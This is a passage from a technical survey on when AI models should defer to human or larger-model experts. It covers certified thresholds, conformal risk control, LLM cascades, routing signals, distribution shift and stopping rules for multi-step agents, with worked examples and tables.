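Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) generalize this in *Learn then Test*. For each threshold, the developer tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit, and certifies the threshold if the test rejects that hypothesis. Any testing procedure works if it keeps the chance of even one false rejection below $\delta$.

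One such procedure, fixed-sequence testing, avoids dividing $\delta$. The developer orders the thresholds before seeing the sample, usually from strictest to most lenient, then tests each with the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This guarantee holds even if the error rate doesn't rise steadily along the order.

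| Confidence threshold | Cases kept | Errors | Errors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1 | pass |
| 0.90 | 160 | 3 | 3 | pass |
| 0.85 | 220 | 7 | 5 | fail |
| 0.80 | 300 | 8 | 8 | not tested |

In this example the developer uses 0.90. The last threshold would have passed, but the search has to stop at 0.85. A Bonferroni correction for four thresholds would have certified none of them. The starting point also matters, because a threshold that keeps fewer than 59 cases fails even with no errors and ends the search.

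### A weaker promise that needs fewer cases

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss instead. Their method applies to any loss that has a maximum $B$ and never increases as the rule becomes more cautious. With $n$ labelled cases and an average loss of $\hat R$ on them, the developer picks the least cautious threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

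The second term acts as if one more case had the worst possible loss. The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$. With $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, 19 cases with no loss are enough. But the expectation also averages over the samples the developer might have drawn. An unlucky sample can produce a rule whose error rate is well above 5%, and the method gives no figure for how often that happens.

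The error rate among kept cases also breaks the requirement on the loss. If a model gets 5 of 100 kept cases wrong and a stricter threshold defers 10 that it got right, the rate rises from 5% to 5.6%. The developer can instead measure the share of all cases that the model both keeps and gets wrong, which never rises as the threshold gets stricter. But a system that keeps only 20% of its cases could meet a 5% limit on this measure and still be wrong on a quarter of the cases it keeps.

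*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to the error rate among kept cases. The limit has an extra term that depends on how far the threshold moves when one case is removed from the sample. The printed bound omits a division by the share of cases kept, so for a system that keeps a fifth of its cases, the extra term should be five times as large as printed.

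### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, made this kind of promise for inherited models. The models predicted which of two texts people would prefer, such as two chatbot answers or two summaries. Mistral-7B judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 wasn't confident enough. If GPT-4 wasn't confident enough either, the system gave no answer.

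The models' own confidence was unreliable. On one benchmark, GPT-4 agreed with people 72% of the time, and its calibration error was 0.217. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted each model up to five times, with a different set of example preferences each time, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. This reduced GPT-4's calibration error to 0.095. The method needs access to token probabilities but not to the model's weights.

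They set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled comparisons, at 90% confidence. They gave each of the three models a third of $\delta$, and set each threshold after the first using only the cases that the earlier models had deferred. If each model's error rate is within the limit on the cases it keeps, the cascade's error rate is too, because it is a weighted average of the models' rates.

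Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. The table shows how many comparisons each system judged and how often its agreement with people reached the target.

| | Summaries, 90% target: judged | Target met | Chatbot answers, 85% target: judged | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the target as its confidence threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
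| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a safety margin | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold that just reaches the target on the labelled sample misses it on new cases about half the time. On the summaries, the share of comparisons the cascade judged was only two percentage points lower, but it met the target almost twice as often. On the chatbot answers, it used GPT-4 for only 17.5% of its judgements.

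The cost depends on the number of prompts. With five prompts per model, the cascade that judged chatbot answers cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt and a lower target of 80% agreement with people, it cost about a fifth as much and judged 77.6% of the comparisons. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time, so it could not have met that target without abstaining.

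### READY: testing the rule together with its reviewers

A limit on kept cases leaves out the mistakes that experts make on the rest. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, include them. If the model keeps a share $q$ of the cases and is right on a fraction $a$ of those, and reviewers are right on a fraction $a_h$ of the others, the reliability of the whole system is

$$q\,a+(1-q)\,a_h.$$

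READY separates choosing a deferral rule, which Chatrath and colleagues call an oversight policy, from testing it. In their experiment, 16 AI agents audited 750 patient cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in its report, and the rule sent reports with confidence below a threshold to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold on 375 cases, froze it, and tested it on the other 375. A rule qualified if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reached the target. If a rule fails, the developer can't adjust it and test it again on the same cases.

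They aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing the threshold, because a rule that barely succeeds on one sample probably does so partly by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules qualified with this margin and 46% without it.

| Agent, with a 76% target | Sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | yes |
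| GPT-5.4 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | yes |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same accuracy on their own, but Sonnet 5 needed less review, mainly because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five distinct confidence values, and it met the target with the margin only when people reviewed every answer.

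The weak point of these results is reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed to be 90% and didn't measure. They report that the rule for Claude Opus 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right on at least 69% of those cases, but the rule for GPT-5.6 Luna would need at least 89%. The 90% assumption could be optimistic, because reviewers receive the cases on which the agent was least sure, and those may be harder for people too.

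The 95% confidence also applies to each agent separately. An organisation that tests all 16 and uses the results to pick the best one has the same problem as a developer who tries many thresholds.

### What the limit does not cover

A limit on the error rate applies to the average over all kept cases. Suppose 90% of these cases are routine, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% come from patients with a rare condition, with an error rate of 32%. The overall rate is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.32=0.05$, so the system meets a 5% limit even though it is wrong in almost a third of the kept cases from patients with the rare condition.

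The developer can certify each group separately, but this takes more labelled cases. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many are needed for a 10% limit at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 kept cases for an 80% chance of passing. Fifty groups certified together need 450 each, or 22,500 in total. If the true rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407, because the sample must distinguish 9% from 10%. The number of cases needed per group therefore rises much less from adding groups than from having an error rate close to the limit.

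A rule can also meet the limit by deferring nearly everything. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules for two small Qwen3 models with a 5% error limit. In most runs, the rules that used only data from the original setting found no acceptable threshold. On inputs from changed settings, these rules kept none of the smaller model's cases and 1.4% of the larger one's. An error limit therefore means little unless the developer also reports coverage.

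### When the inputs change

All these promises depend on future cases resembling the sample. In the example with rare patients, if their share of the kept cases grows from 10% to 20%, the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, even though the model and the rule stay the same. The promises also don't cover inputs that someone has chosen to mislead the rule.

Small changes in the data after thresholds are set may do little harm. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from other chatbots. The cascade still met the 85% target in 91.0% of runs, although it judged only 55.4% of the comparisons.

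A larger change can make the rule useless. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on hard questions and tested them on easy ones. The system answered none of the easy questions, though with thresholds set on easy questions it could have answered all of them with an average error of 0.8%. When thresholds set on easy questions were tested on hard ones, the system again answered nothing. This was the right outcome, because the models erred on more than the permitted 10% of hard questions, but it wasn't guaranteed, because easy questions contain no information about the error rate on hard ones.

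### When the experts change

A change in the experts doesn't affect a limit on the error rate among kept cases, but it can make the deferral rule harmful. In the running example, deferring group B stops being worthwhile once the expert's error rate on that group rises from 5% to more than 25%.

Such changes can happen within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers a radiologist who tires during a shift of ten hours or more and partly recovers after lunch. Its method lets the expert's estimated accuracy vary with the time or other information about the expert's current state. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies rules that keep learning while experts come and go, including experts whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random. A READY-style promise about the whole system would need new evidence after any such change, because the formula includes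 reviewers' accuracy.

### When the provider changes the model

A hosted model can change in ways that customers can't inspect, and even a change of settings can invalidate a promised error rate. For example, halving the softmax temperature turns probabilities of 80% and 20% for two answers into 94% and 6%. The top answer would then pass a threshold of 90%, although the model is no more likely to be right.

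Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this effect on a related promise, in which the system returns a set of answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, at a temperature of 0.5 and with weights stored at four-bit precision. The answer sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same settings, but only 63.9% on average, and 50.8% in the worst case, when it came from other temperatures or precisions. The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets larger than necessary.

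A developer who knows the possible settings can calculate a threshold for each and use the most cautious one. The promised error rate then holds in all of those settings, but the sets of answers are larger.

Moving to a new version of a model can change its output on the same input. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared successive versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models that graded other models' output. Switching versions changed more verdicts than regrading with the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. The paper proposes having the new version grade a small set of reference cases and adjusting its scores to match. In a test that used Qwen to select the top 30% of items on a limited budget, the adjustment raised agreement with a full regrading from an F1 score of 0.777 to 0.833, where 1 is perfect.

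A deferral rule needs refitting at least as often as the provider retires the model it was fitted to. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Going by the dates in their names, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when it is withdrawn, and the April 2025 version of o3 will have lasted 20. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o lasted 29. Even a developer who keeps each version for as long as possible will have to test the rule again every year or two.

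Under READY, the developer can recalculate from saved records when only the target, the costs or the assumption about reviewers changes. A material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires new runs. Chatrath and colleagues leave detecting such changes during use to later work.

A rise in the error rate is hard to detect in use because experts see only the deferred cases. Errors on kept cases go unnoticed unless the developer has people check a random sample of those cases. Suppose the developer checks 100 kept cases a month and raises an alarm at 10 or more errors. If the true error rate were 5%, about 3% of months would produce a false alarm. If the rate doubled to 10%, the first month's check would have only a 55% chance of raising the alarm.

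## Fixed language models that generate text

Most of the rules described so far assume a model that picks one label from a short list. But a model that writes text with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens, so a network can't have a separate output for each, as the one-stage losses require. Many of these texts also mean the same thing. A model may put almost all its probability on answers that name Canberra as the capital of Australia, but split it between "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and a full sentence, so that no single answer looks likely.

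Quality comes in degrees, too. A translation can be slightly clumsy or badly wrong, and two good translations of a sentence may have few words in common. The best rule for a fixed model still applies if expected quality takes the place of accuracy. Write $q_h(x)$ for the expected quality of the acting model's text on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q_m(x)$ for the expert's. The rule defers when

$$q_m(x)-q_h(x)\;\ge\;c.$$

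The hard part is estimating these qualities. Someone has to grade texts for the training records, and the running system needs a signal that predicts the grades before the expert answers.

### Token probabilities and the length of the answer

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, started from the obvious extension of Chow's rule. A language model gives a probability to each token in turn, and the probability of the whole text is their product, so its logarithm is a sum:

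$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Chow-Sum is a threshold on the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities. It penalises long answers. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.77 and a 40-token answer has a probability of 0.13.

Chow-Average divides the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which can hide a single low-probability token. Suppose a 20-token answer has 19 tokens with probability 0.99 and one, a person's name, with probability 0.20. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.91. Chow-Average would therefore defer an answer with all 20 tokens at 0.90 before this one, even though this one probably names the wrong person.

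Averaging also over-corrects for length. In French-to-English translation, Chow-Average mostly deferred short outputs, probably because the model's token probabilities rose as a sentence went on. The small model's longest translations often contained repeated text, which a larger model could fix, so length is still somewhat useful for deciding when to defer.

Gupta and colleagues looked at quantiles of the token probabilities. The lowest value flagged repetitions and unknown characters, while the 0.8 quantile flagged short, uncertain outputs. No single quantile worked best on every task, so they trained a five-layer network on a set of quantiles plus the sum and the average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict whether only the large model would be right. For translation, it learned to predict the difference between the two models' scores on BLEURT, an automatic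 measure of how close a translation is to a reference.

The acting model was Google's FLAN-T5 Base, which deferred to FLAN-T5 Large. Both had been trained on a broad mix of tasks phrased as instructions (instruction tuning), so they lie somewhere between task-trained and inherited models. The table shows how much each rule changed quality, averaged over all deferral rates, compared with deferring at random.

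| Dataset | Chow-Sum | Chow-Average | Trained on quantiles | With embeddings added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (classification) | −2.6% | −0.3% | +10.4% | +12.2% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | −13.1% | +3.6% | +15.5% | +19.6% |
| German to French | 0.0% | +0.5% | +3.6% | +3.7% |
| French to English | +2.8% | −1.0% | +3.0% | +2.9% |
| SQuAD (reading) | +2.2% | +1.7% | +2.0% | +2.8% |
| TyDiQA, Indonesian | +7.4% | +3.9% | +2.2% | +5.4% |

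The trained rejector was the safest choice, falling below random deferral on only one of 17 datasets, by 0.2%. But it beat the plain sum on only nine, tied on two and lost on six. Its large gain on TriviaQA is also less impressive in absolute terms, because the cascade averaged only about 10% accuracy there. The method in the last column uses internal activations from both models, including the first layer of the large one, so most customers of a hosted model can't use it.

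The training target may have limited the rejector's performance. It assigns the same value to cases where only the small model is right and cases where both models are right, so the network never learns where deferring does harm. Diff-01, the target that Jitkrittum and colleagues used for image classifiers, assigns −1 when only the small model is right.

### Grading the outputs of one fixed model

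Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, studied decontextualisation, which means editing a sentence from a passage so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name. One-stage training fails from the start on this task because it continually changes the model, and so requires a way to check whether any answer the model might give is right. In classification, the answer can be checked against the label. Here, the training data contain one reference edit for each sentence, but many others would be equally good.

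If the model is fixed, it gives one output per sentence, and a person can grade that output once. The earlier guarantees from Cortes and colleagues no longer apply, because they concern minimising a loss over the model and the rejector together, and an imperfect fixed model rules out that minimum. Mohri and colleagues adapted the loss to train the rejector alone. With a positive score $r(x)$ meaning "reject", it is

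$$e^{-\frac{\alpha}{2}(r(x)+a)}\;+\;c\,e^{\beta r(x)},$$

where $a$ is 1 if the grader accepted the output and −1 otherwise. The first term is largest when the rejector keeps a wrong output, and the second charges for rejection.

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can't both be arbitrary. The best rule rejects when the chance of error exceeds $c$, so the average loss should have its lowest point at $r=0$ when that chance is exactly $c$. Setting the slope to zero there gives

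$$\beta=\frac{\alpha}{2c}\Big(c\,e^{\alpha/2}+(1-c)\,e^{-\alpha/2}\Big).$$

For $\alpha=4$ and $c=0.07$, this is about 18.4. With this choice, the lowest point lies on the correct side of zero for every probability of error, and Mohri and colleagues proved a square-root bound of the kind described earlier. The bound applies when the rejector is chosen from all possible functions.

They graded 2,000 outputs of a first-stage mT5 model that had already been fine-tuned for decontextualisation. They judged 51% of the edits correct and 11% wrong. The other 38% relied on information found only in the page's title. They counted these as correct, but counting them as wrong would raise the error rate to 49%.

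The rejector was another large T5 model, fine-tuned on 1,500 of the grades and tested on the other 500, with four different splits. At $c=0.07$ the system kept 90.6% of the outputs and erred on 5.1% of those. A perfect rejector could have kept 93.6% at an error rate of 5%. A rejector trained with ordinary cross-entropy kept only 64.4% at about the same error rate.

That gap of 26 points is surprising, because cross-entropy also leads to the best rule given enough data. But each training split contained only about 165 wrong outputs, and the cross-entropy threshold was chosen on 250 cases, half of a validation set. The new loss directly targets one value of $c$ and usually needs no separate threshold, which probably matters most when errors are this scarce.

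Records graded by hand also apply to only one model, because a replacement model's edits would need new grades. Some edits took several minutes to grade, and at three minutes each, grading 2,000 would take 100 hours.

### Signals for a rejector

More recent work compares several signals a rejector could use, many of which need only text. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

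Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, used the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 as the acting model and the 12-billion version as the expert. The test set was 250 school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. To measure disagreement, they asked the small model the same question several times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups' shares, which is zero if all the answers agree. Ten answers that split 7, 2 and 1 have an entropy of 0.35 on a scale where ten different answers score 1.

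In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a second model that reads the question and the answer and returns a probability that the answer is right. They trained it on 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In the table, the results on 20 benchmarks come from their paper.

| What the rejector uses | Access | Test | AUROC | Added cost per case |
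|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question, compared with 150 earlier ones | text | GSM8K | 0.61 | one embedding |
| Five sampled answers | text | GSM8K | 0.87 | four more answers |
| Token probabilities | probabilities | GSM8K | 0.65 | none |
| The model's stated confidence | text | 20 benchmarks | 0.61 | a few tokens |
| A judge model without special training | text | 20 benchmarks | 0.53 | one call to the judge |
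| Pinocchio | text | 20 benchmarks | 0.86 | one pass through a small model |

Results from different tests are not comparable, since a signal's AUROC depends heavily on the questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that token probabilities and stated confidence require only a single generation. *UQLM* (2025), a Python package of such measures, includes an intermediate option where the model generates one extra reply about whether its answer is true, and the rejector uses the probability of "true".

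#### The question alone

A rejector that uses only the question can decide before the acting model runs, so the model never has to run on deferred cases. But its score can't reflect whether the model happened to answer well, and good results on a benchmark may only show that the difficulty of its questions is easy to predict. On synthetic arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues predicted the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84 just by multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations. Drawing ten samples from the model predicted mistakes about as well. On GSM8K, sampling clearly beat even a score based on the number of steps in the reference solution, so there it captured more than difficulty.

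Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, trained an input-only rejector for extractive question answering, where the answer is a stretch of words in a given passage. The system has to choose only the first and last words of the answer, so there is again a short list of labels. The acting model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, had not been fine-tuned for the task, so it counts as inherited. The experts were two specialised models, ALBERT-Base and the larger ALBERT-XXL.

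The rejector has 4.39 million parameters, 0.35% of Llama's size. It scores all three options separately for the answer's first and last words, adds each option's two scores, and sends the whole question to the option with the best total. It is trained with the two-stage loss that weights each option by the costs of the others. As in the earlier two-stage bounds, the guarantee includes the frozen model's own excess error, here for both the first and last words. That error may be large for an untuned Llama.

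On all three datasets, the learned rule had a much lower deferral loss than random allocation at every consultation cost tested. Montreuil and colleagues also report that the system was at least four times as efficient as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with comparable accuracy. Their comparison with older routers is harder to trust. It divides accuracy by the cost of consultation, and the new method scores 12.16 at a price of 0.25 and 3.04 at a price of 0.50. If the cost is the price times the share of questions deferred, that share must have roughly doubled when the price doubled, whereas a sound rule would defer less at the higher price.

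#### Repeated samples and agreement

Sampling is accurate on GSM8K but expensive. If one answer from the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one from the small model, a system that takes $k$ samples and defers a share $\rho$ of cases costs $k+\rho\gamma$ per case. It is cheaper than always using the large model only if

$$\gamma>\frac{k}{1-\rho}.$$

Pishehvar and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at 12 from the models' sizes. With ten samples and a deferral rate of 56%, the cascade uses 16.7 units of compute per question, 39% more than sending every question to the large model. Five samples give almost the same AUROC as ten. Combining five samples with token probabilities at a deferral rate of 40% reduces compute to 9.8 units and gives an accuracy of 50.8%, compared with 48.4% for the large model alone. The difference is six questions out of 250, and the setting was picked on those same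 questions. Both models' accuracy is low for school arithmetic, possibly because the 256-token limit cut some solutions short.

Repeated sampling misses errors that a model makes every time. When Hayes and colleagues sampled an 8-billion-parameter Llama on harder benchmarks, several sampling methods stayed near chance, and more samples didn't help. The same methods worked on easy questions with short answers. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* that abstaining based on entropy was unreliable for some models, and that adding a classifier trained to predict correctness generally improved it. Such classifiers often use the model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights.

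Different models are less likely to repeat the same mistake. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) ran three small models on each question and deferred to Llama 3.1 70B when their answers differed in meaning. This cascade scored 84.3% on SQuAD with 40% of the large model's computation, compared with 82.3% for the best cascade based on token probabilities and 82.7% for the large model alone. Part of the gain came from choosing the best of three answers. On TriviaQA, where the models had to answer from memory, the token-probability cascade did better, scoring 77.6% against 75.0%.

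#### Why a better error detector may gain little

A signal that finds the small model's mistakes is useful only if the large model can correct them. Dylan Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives an exact formula for this. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gain in accuracy over random deferral is

$$p_S(1-p_S)\big(A_S-\tfrac12\big)\;-\;p_L(1-p_L)\big(A_L-\tfrac12\big),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_L$ are the accuracies of the small and large models, and $A_S$ and $A_L$ are the signal's AUROCs for their respective mistakes. The second term is the penalty for deferring questions that are hard for both.

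On the 250 GSM8K problems, the small model's accuracy was 0.372 and the large model's was 0.484. The entropy of ten samples had an AUROC of 0.871 for finding the small model's mistakes and 0.639 for the large model's, which gives a gain of about 0.052. Token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.647 and 0.490, for a gain of about 0.037. They were far worse at finding the small model's mistakes but still gave about 70% of the gain from entropy, because they did not also pick out the large model's mistakes. The probabilities came from the answer that won the vote among ten samples, so a single answer's probabilities might do worse.

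#### A second model's assessment

Pinocchio needs one pass through a second model, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters kept 99% of the larger version's AUROC. The untrained judge scored 0.53, so the graded examples probably matter more than using a second model. On questions that some models got right and others wrong, Pinocchio ranked the right answers higher, so it does more than recognise hard questions.

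Its main AUROC of 0.863 is probably too optimistic for a new deployment, because the input included the names of the benchmark and the answering model. Without those names, AUROC fell to 0.813. A hospital's own cases have no benchmark name. On 13 models absent from the training data, AUROC averaged 0.814. The probabilities transferred less well than the ranking. On four open models the calibration error was 0.259, although recalibrating on 100 labelled answers cut it to below 0.08.

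### The price of hidden token probabilities

Nobody appears to have directly measured how much a deferral rule loses when a provider hides a frontier model's token probabilities. Bouchard's study comes closest. It built cascades from a pool of eight models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, and compared rejectors trained on five token-probability scores with rejectors trained on embeddings of the question and answer, which need only text. One pair of rejectors predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. The table shows how many percentage points a cascade of up to two models gained over the best single model within the same budget.

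| Benchmark | Correctness, from probabilities | Correctness, from text | Difference, from probabilities | Difference, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| MATH | 2.4 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA | 7.5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 6.0 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Average | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

Predicting correctness from text loses 1.2 points on average. Predicting the difference from text loses nothing on average, probably because text reveals the subject of a question, which helps predict where the next model will be better. However, predicting the difference still loses 1.6 points on MMLU.

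The true loss from hidden probabilities could be larger, because no rejector in the comparison used text and probabilities together. Text-based rejectors also need more labelled data. A threshold on one token score, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, gained 5.5 points on average, and only the threshold had to be trained. The text-based rule was also more fragile. When the developer's search could choose cascades of up to five models instead of at most two, the rule that predicted the difference from text did 4.5 points worse on SimpleQA, compared with 0.2 points worse when it used token probabilities.

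### Doubt that a stronger model could resolve

A question can be uncertain because the acting model is weak or because the question has no settled answer. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, separate the model's expected loss into a reducible part, which a perfect expert would remove, and an irreducible part, which would remain. The system can then act, defer or abstain, at these expected costs:

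| Action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Act | irreducible + reducible loss |
| Defer | irreducible loss + price of the expert |
| Abstain | fixed penalty |

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 50% on two kinds of question. On the first kind, people split evenly on every question. On the second, everyone agrees on the right answer, which is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. A confidence threshold would treat both kinds alike, and the model's expected squared error is 0.25 on both. But all of that loss is irreducible on the first kind and reducible on the second. If the penalty is 0.05 for deferring and 0.20 for abstaining, the system should abstain on the first kind and defer on the second.

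Distinguishing the two kinds of question requires at least two independent labels per question. "Yes" and "no" are equally common in both kinds, but two labels disagree half the time on the first kind and never on the second. Peale and colleagues therefore collect several labels per input, group inputs by the model's predicted label and confidence, and record how the labels vary within each group. The system can reuse these records without retraining when prices change. The simple estimate is biased when there are few labels per input, so Peale and colleagues recommend a correction. With two labels, the uncorrected estimate of the irreducible loss in the example would be 0.125, half the true value.

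The method clearly beat total uncertainty on synthetic data. On three real datasets, one of labelled photographs and two of sentence pairs, it gained little once the acting model was calibrated, because the reducible and irreducible losses rose and fell together. Its flexibility was more useful. On one of the sentence datasets, a rejector trained for one loss got worse when the loss changed, while the method kept working. All these tests involved classification. Free text would require several people to answer each prompt independently and someone to decide which answers mean the same thing.

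The theory also assumes that the expert's predictions match the true distribution of answers, but a larger language model's often don't. In a small preliminary test by Pishehvar and colleagues on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts, both Gemma models were wrong on 72% of the questions. Those questions had definite answers that neither model produced, so a system would have done better to look them up than to defer.

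## Deferral rules for agents that take many steps

A deferral rule for a classifier or text generator makes one decision per case. An agent that books travel or edits code may make fifty tool calls per task, and the rule can interrupt before any of them, so it has to determine when to hand over as well as whether. Each call also changes the agent's later input. If the agent edits a file wrongly at step 5, the bad file is still part of its input at step 30, and anyone who takes over then has to start with that file. Some calls, such as a payment or a deletion, can't be undone, so handing over one step later may be useless.

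The training records are also weaker, because a finished task shows whether the result was right but seldom at which step an expert should have taken over. To find out, a developer would have to stop the same task at each step and let the expert finish it from there, which means fifty expert runs for one fifty-step task. That may be practical when the expert is a larger model, but hardly when it is a person.

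### How false alarms add up

Suppose a rule wrongly interrupts 2% of the steps that need no help. If the steps are independent, a 50-step task that needs no help finishes uninterrupted with probability $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$, so the rule interrupts about 64% of such tasks. The table shows this share for other error rates and task lengths.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
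|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

In practice, the steps of a task are rarely independent. One odd feature of a task can set off alarms at many steps. With a 2% alarm rate per step, as few as 2% of 50-step tasks are interrupted if those tasks raise an alarm at every step, and all of them are interrupted if each raises exactly one. Because the same rate per step allows such a wide range, a developer has to count interrupted tasks directly.

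Repeated checks also help the rule. A rule with only a 20% chance of detecting a failing task at each step has an 89% chance of detecting it within ten steps, if the chances are independent and the damage hasn't happened by then.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a percentage of flagged cases doesn't define a policy until someone works out how many cases staff will have to review. At 100,000 steps a day, a 2% flag rate means 2,000 daily reviews, which would take 100 hours at three minutes each.

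### Deferral as a stopping problem

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice of when to defer as an optimal-stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop waiting and act. A small model works through $T$ steps. After each one, the rule either lets it continue or hands the task to a larger model for good. The current estimate of the chance that the small model's finished answer will be right is $b$, and the larger model's chance is $q$. The losses are $L$ for a wrong answer, $\gamma$ for a hand-over, and $\kappa$ for each further step by the small model.

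Handing over now has an expected cost of $\gamma+(1-q)L$. Letting the small model finish has an expected cost of $(T-t)\kappa+(1-b)L$. If these were the only options, the rule should hand over when

$$b\;<\;q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

At the last step, this is the best rule for a fixed model from earlier in the report. Before then, the agent can also take one more step and decide afterwards, which is often better. Suppose $L=1$, $\gamma=0.15$ and $q=0.9$, so that handing over has an expected loss of 0.25, and that the penalty for a step is small enough to ignore. Suppose also that $b$ is 0.6 and the next step will move it to either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. If $b$ rises to 0.9, the model finishes with an expected loss of 0.10. If it falls to 0.3, the agent hands over with an expected loss of 0.25. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.175, which is 0.075 less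 than handing over at once, even though the average of $b$ is still 0.6.

The full calculation works backwards from the last step. Let $V_t(b)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards. Then

$$V_t(b)=\min\big\{\gamma+(1-q)L,\;\;\kappa+\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1})]\big\},$$

where the expectation runs over what the next step might reveal. Shaikh proves that the best rule is a threshold on $b$ at each step if the signals are independent once the eventual outcome is given. The threshold can rise or fall during a task. In a simulation with 40 steps and $\kappa=0.002$, it stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step and then jumped to 0.75. The simpler formula above, which ignores the option of waiting, starts at 0.83 and handed over 62% of the tasks after a single step. When Shaikh raised the price of a step to 0.02, the best threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the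 rule handed over at once.

This approach works without the missing labels because the estimate $b$ requires only the final outcome of each training run. A single 50-step run provides 50 partial records to learn from. The backward calculation then determines when to stop.

It does so by assuming that the expert is equally likely to succeed no matter when it takes over, which is doubtful for an agent that acts on the world. Suppose that in the bad case above, the extra step does damage that lowers the larger model's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.75. Handing over after that step then costs 0.40, which raises the average cost of waiting to 0.25, so waiting has no benefit.

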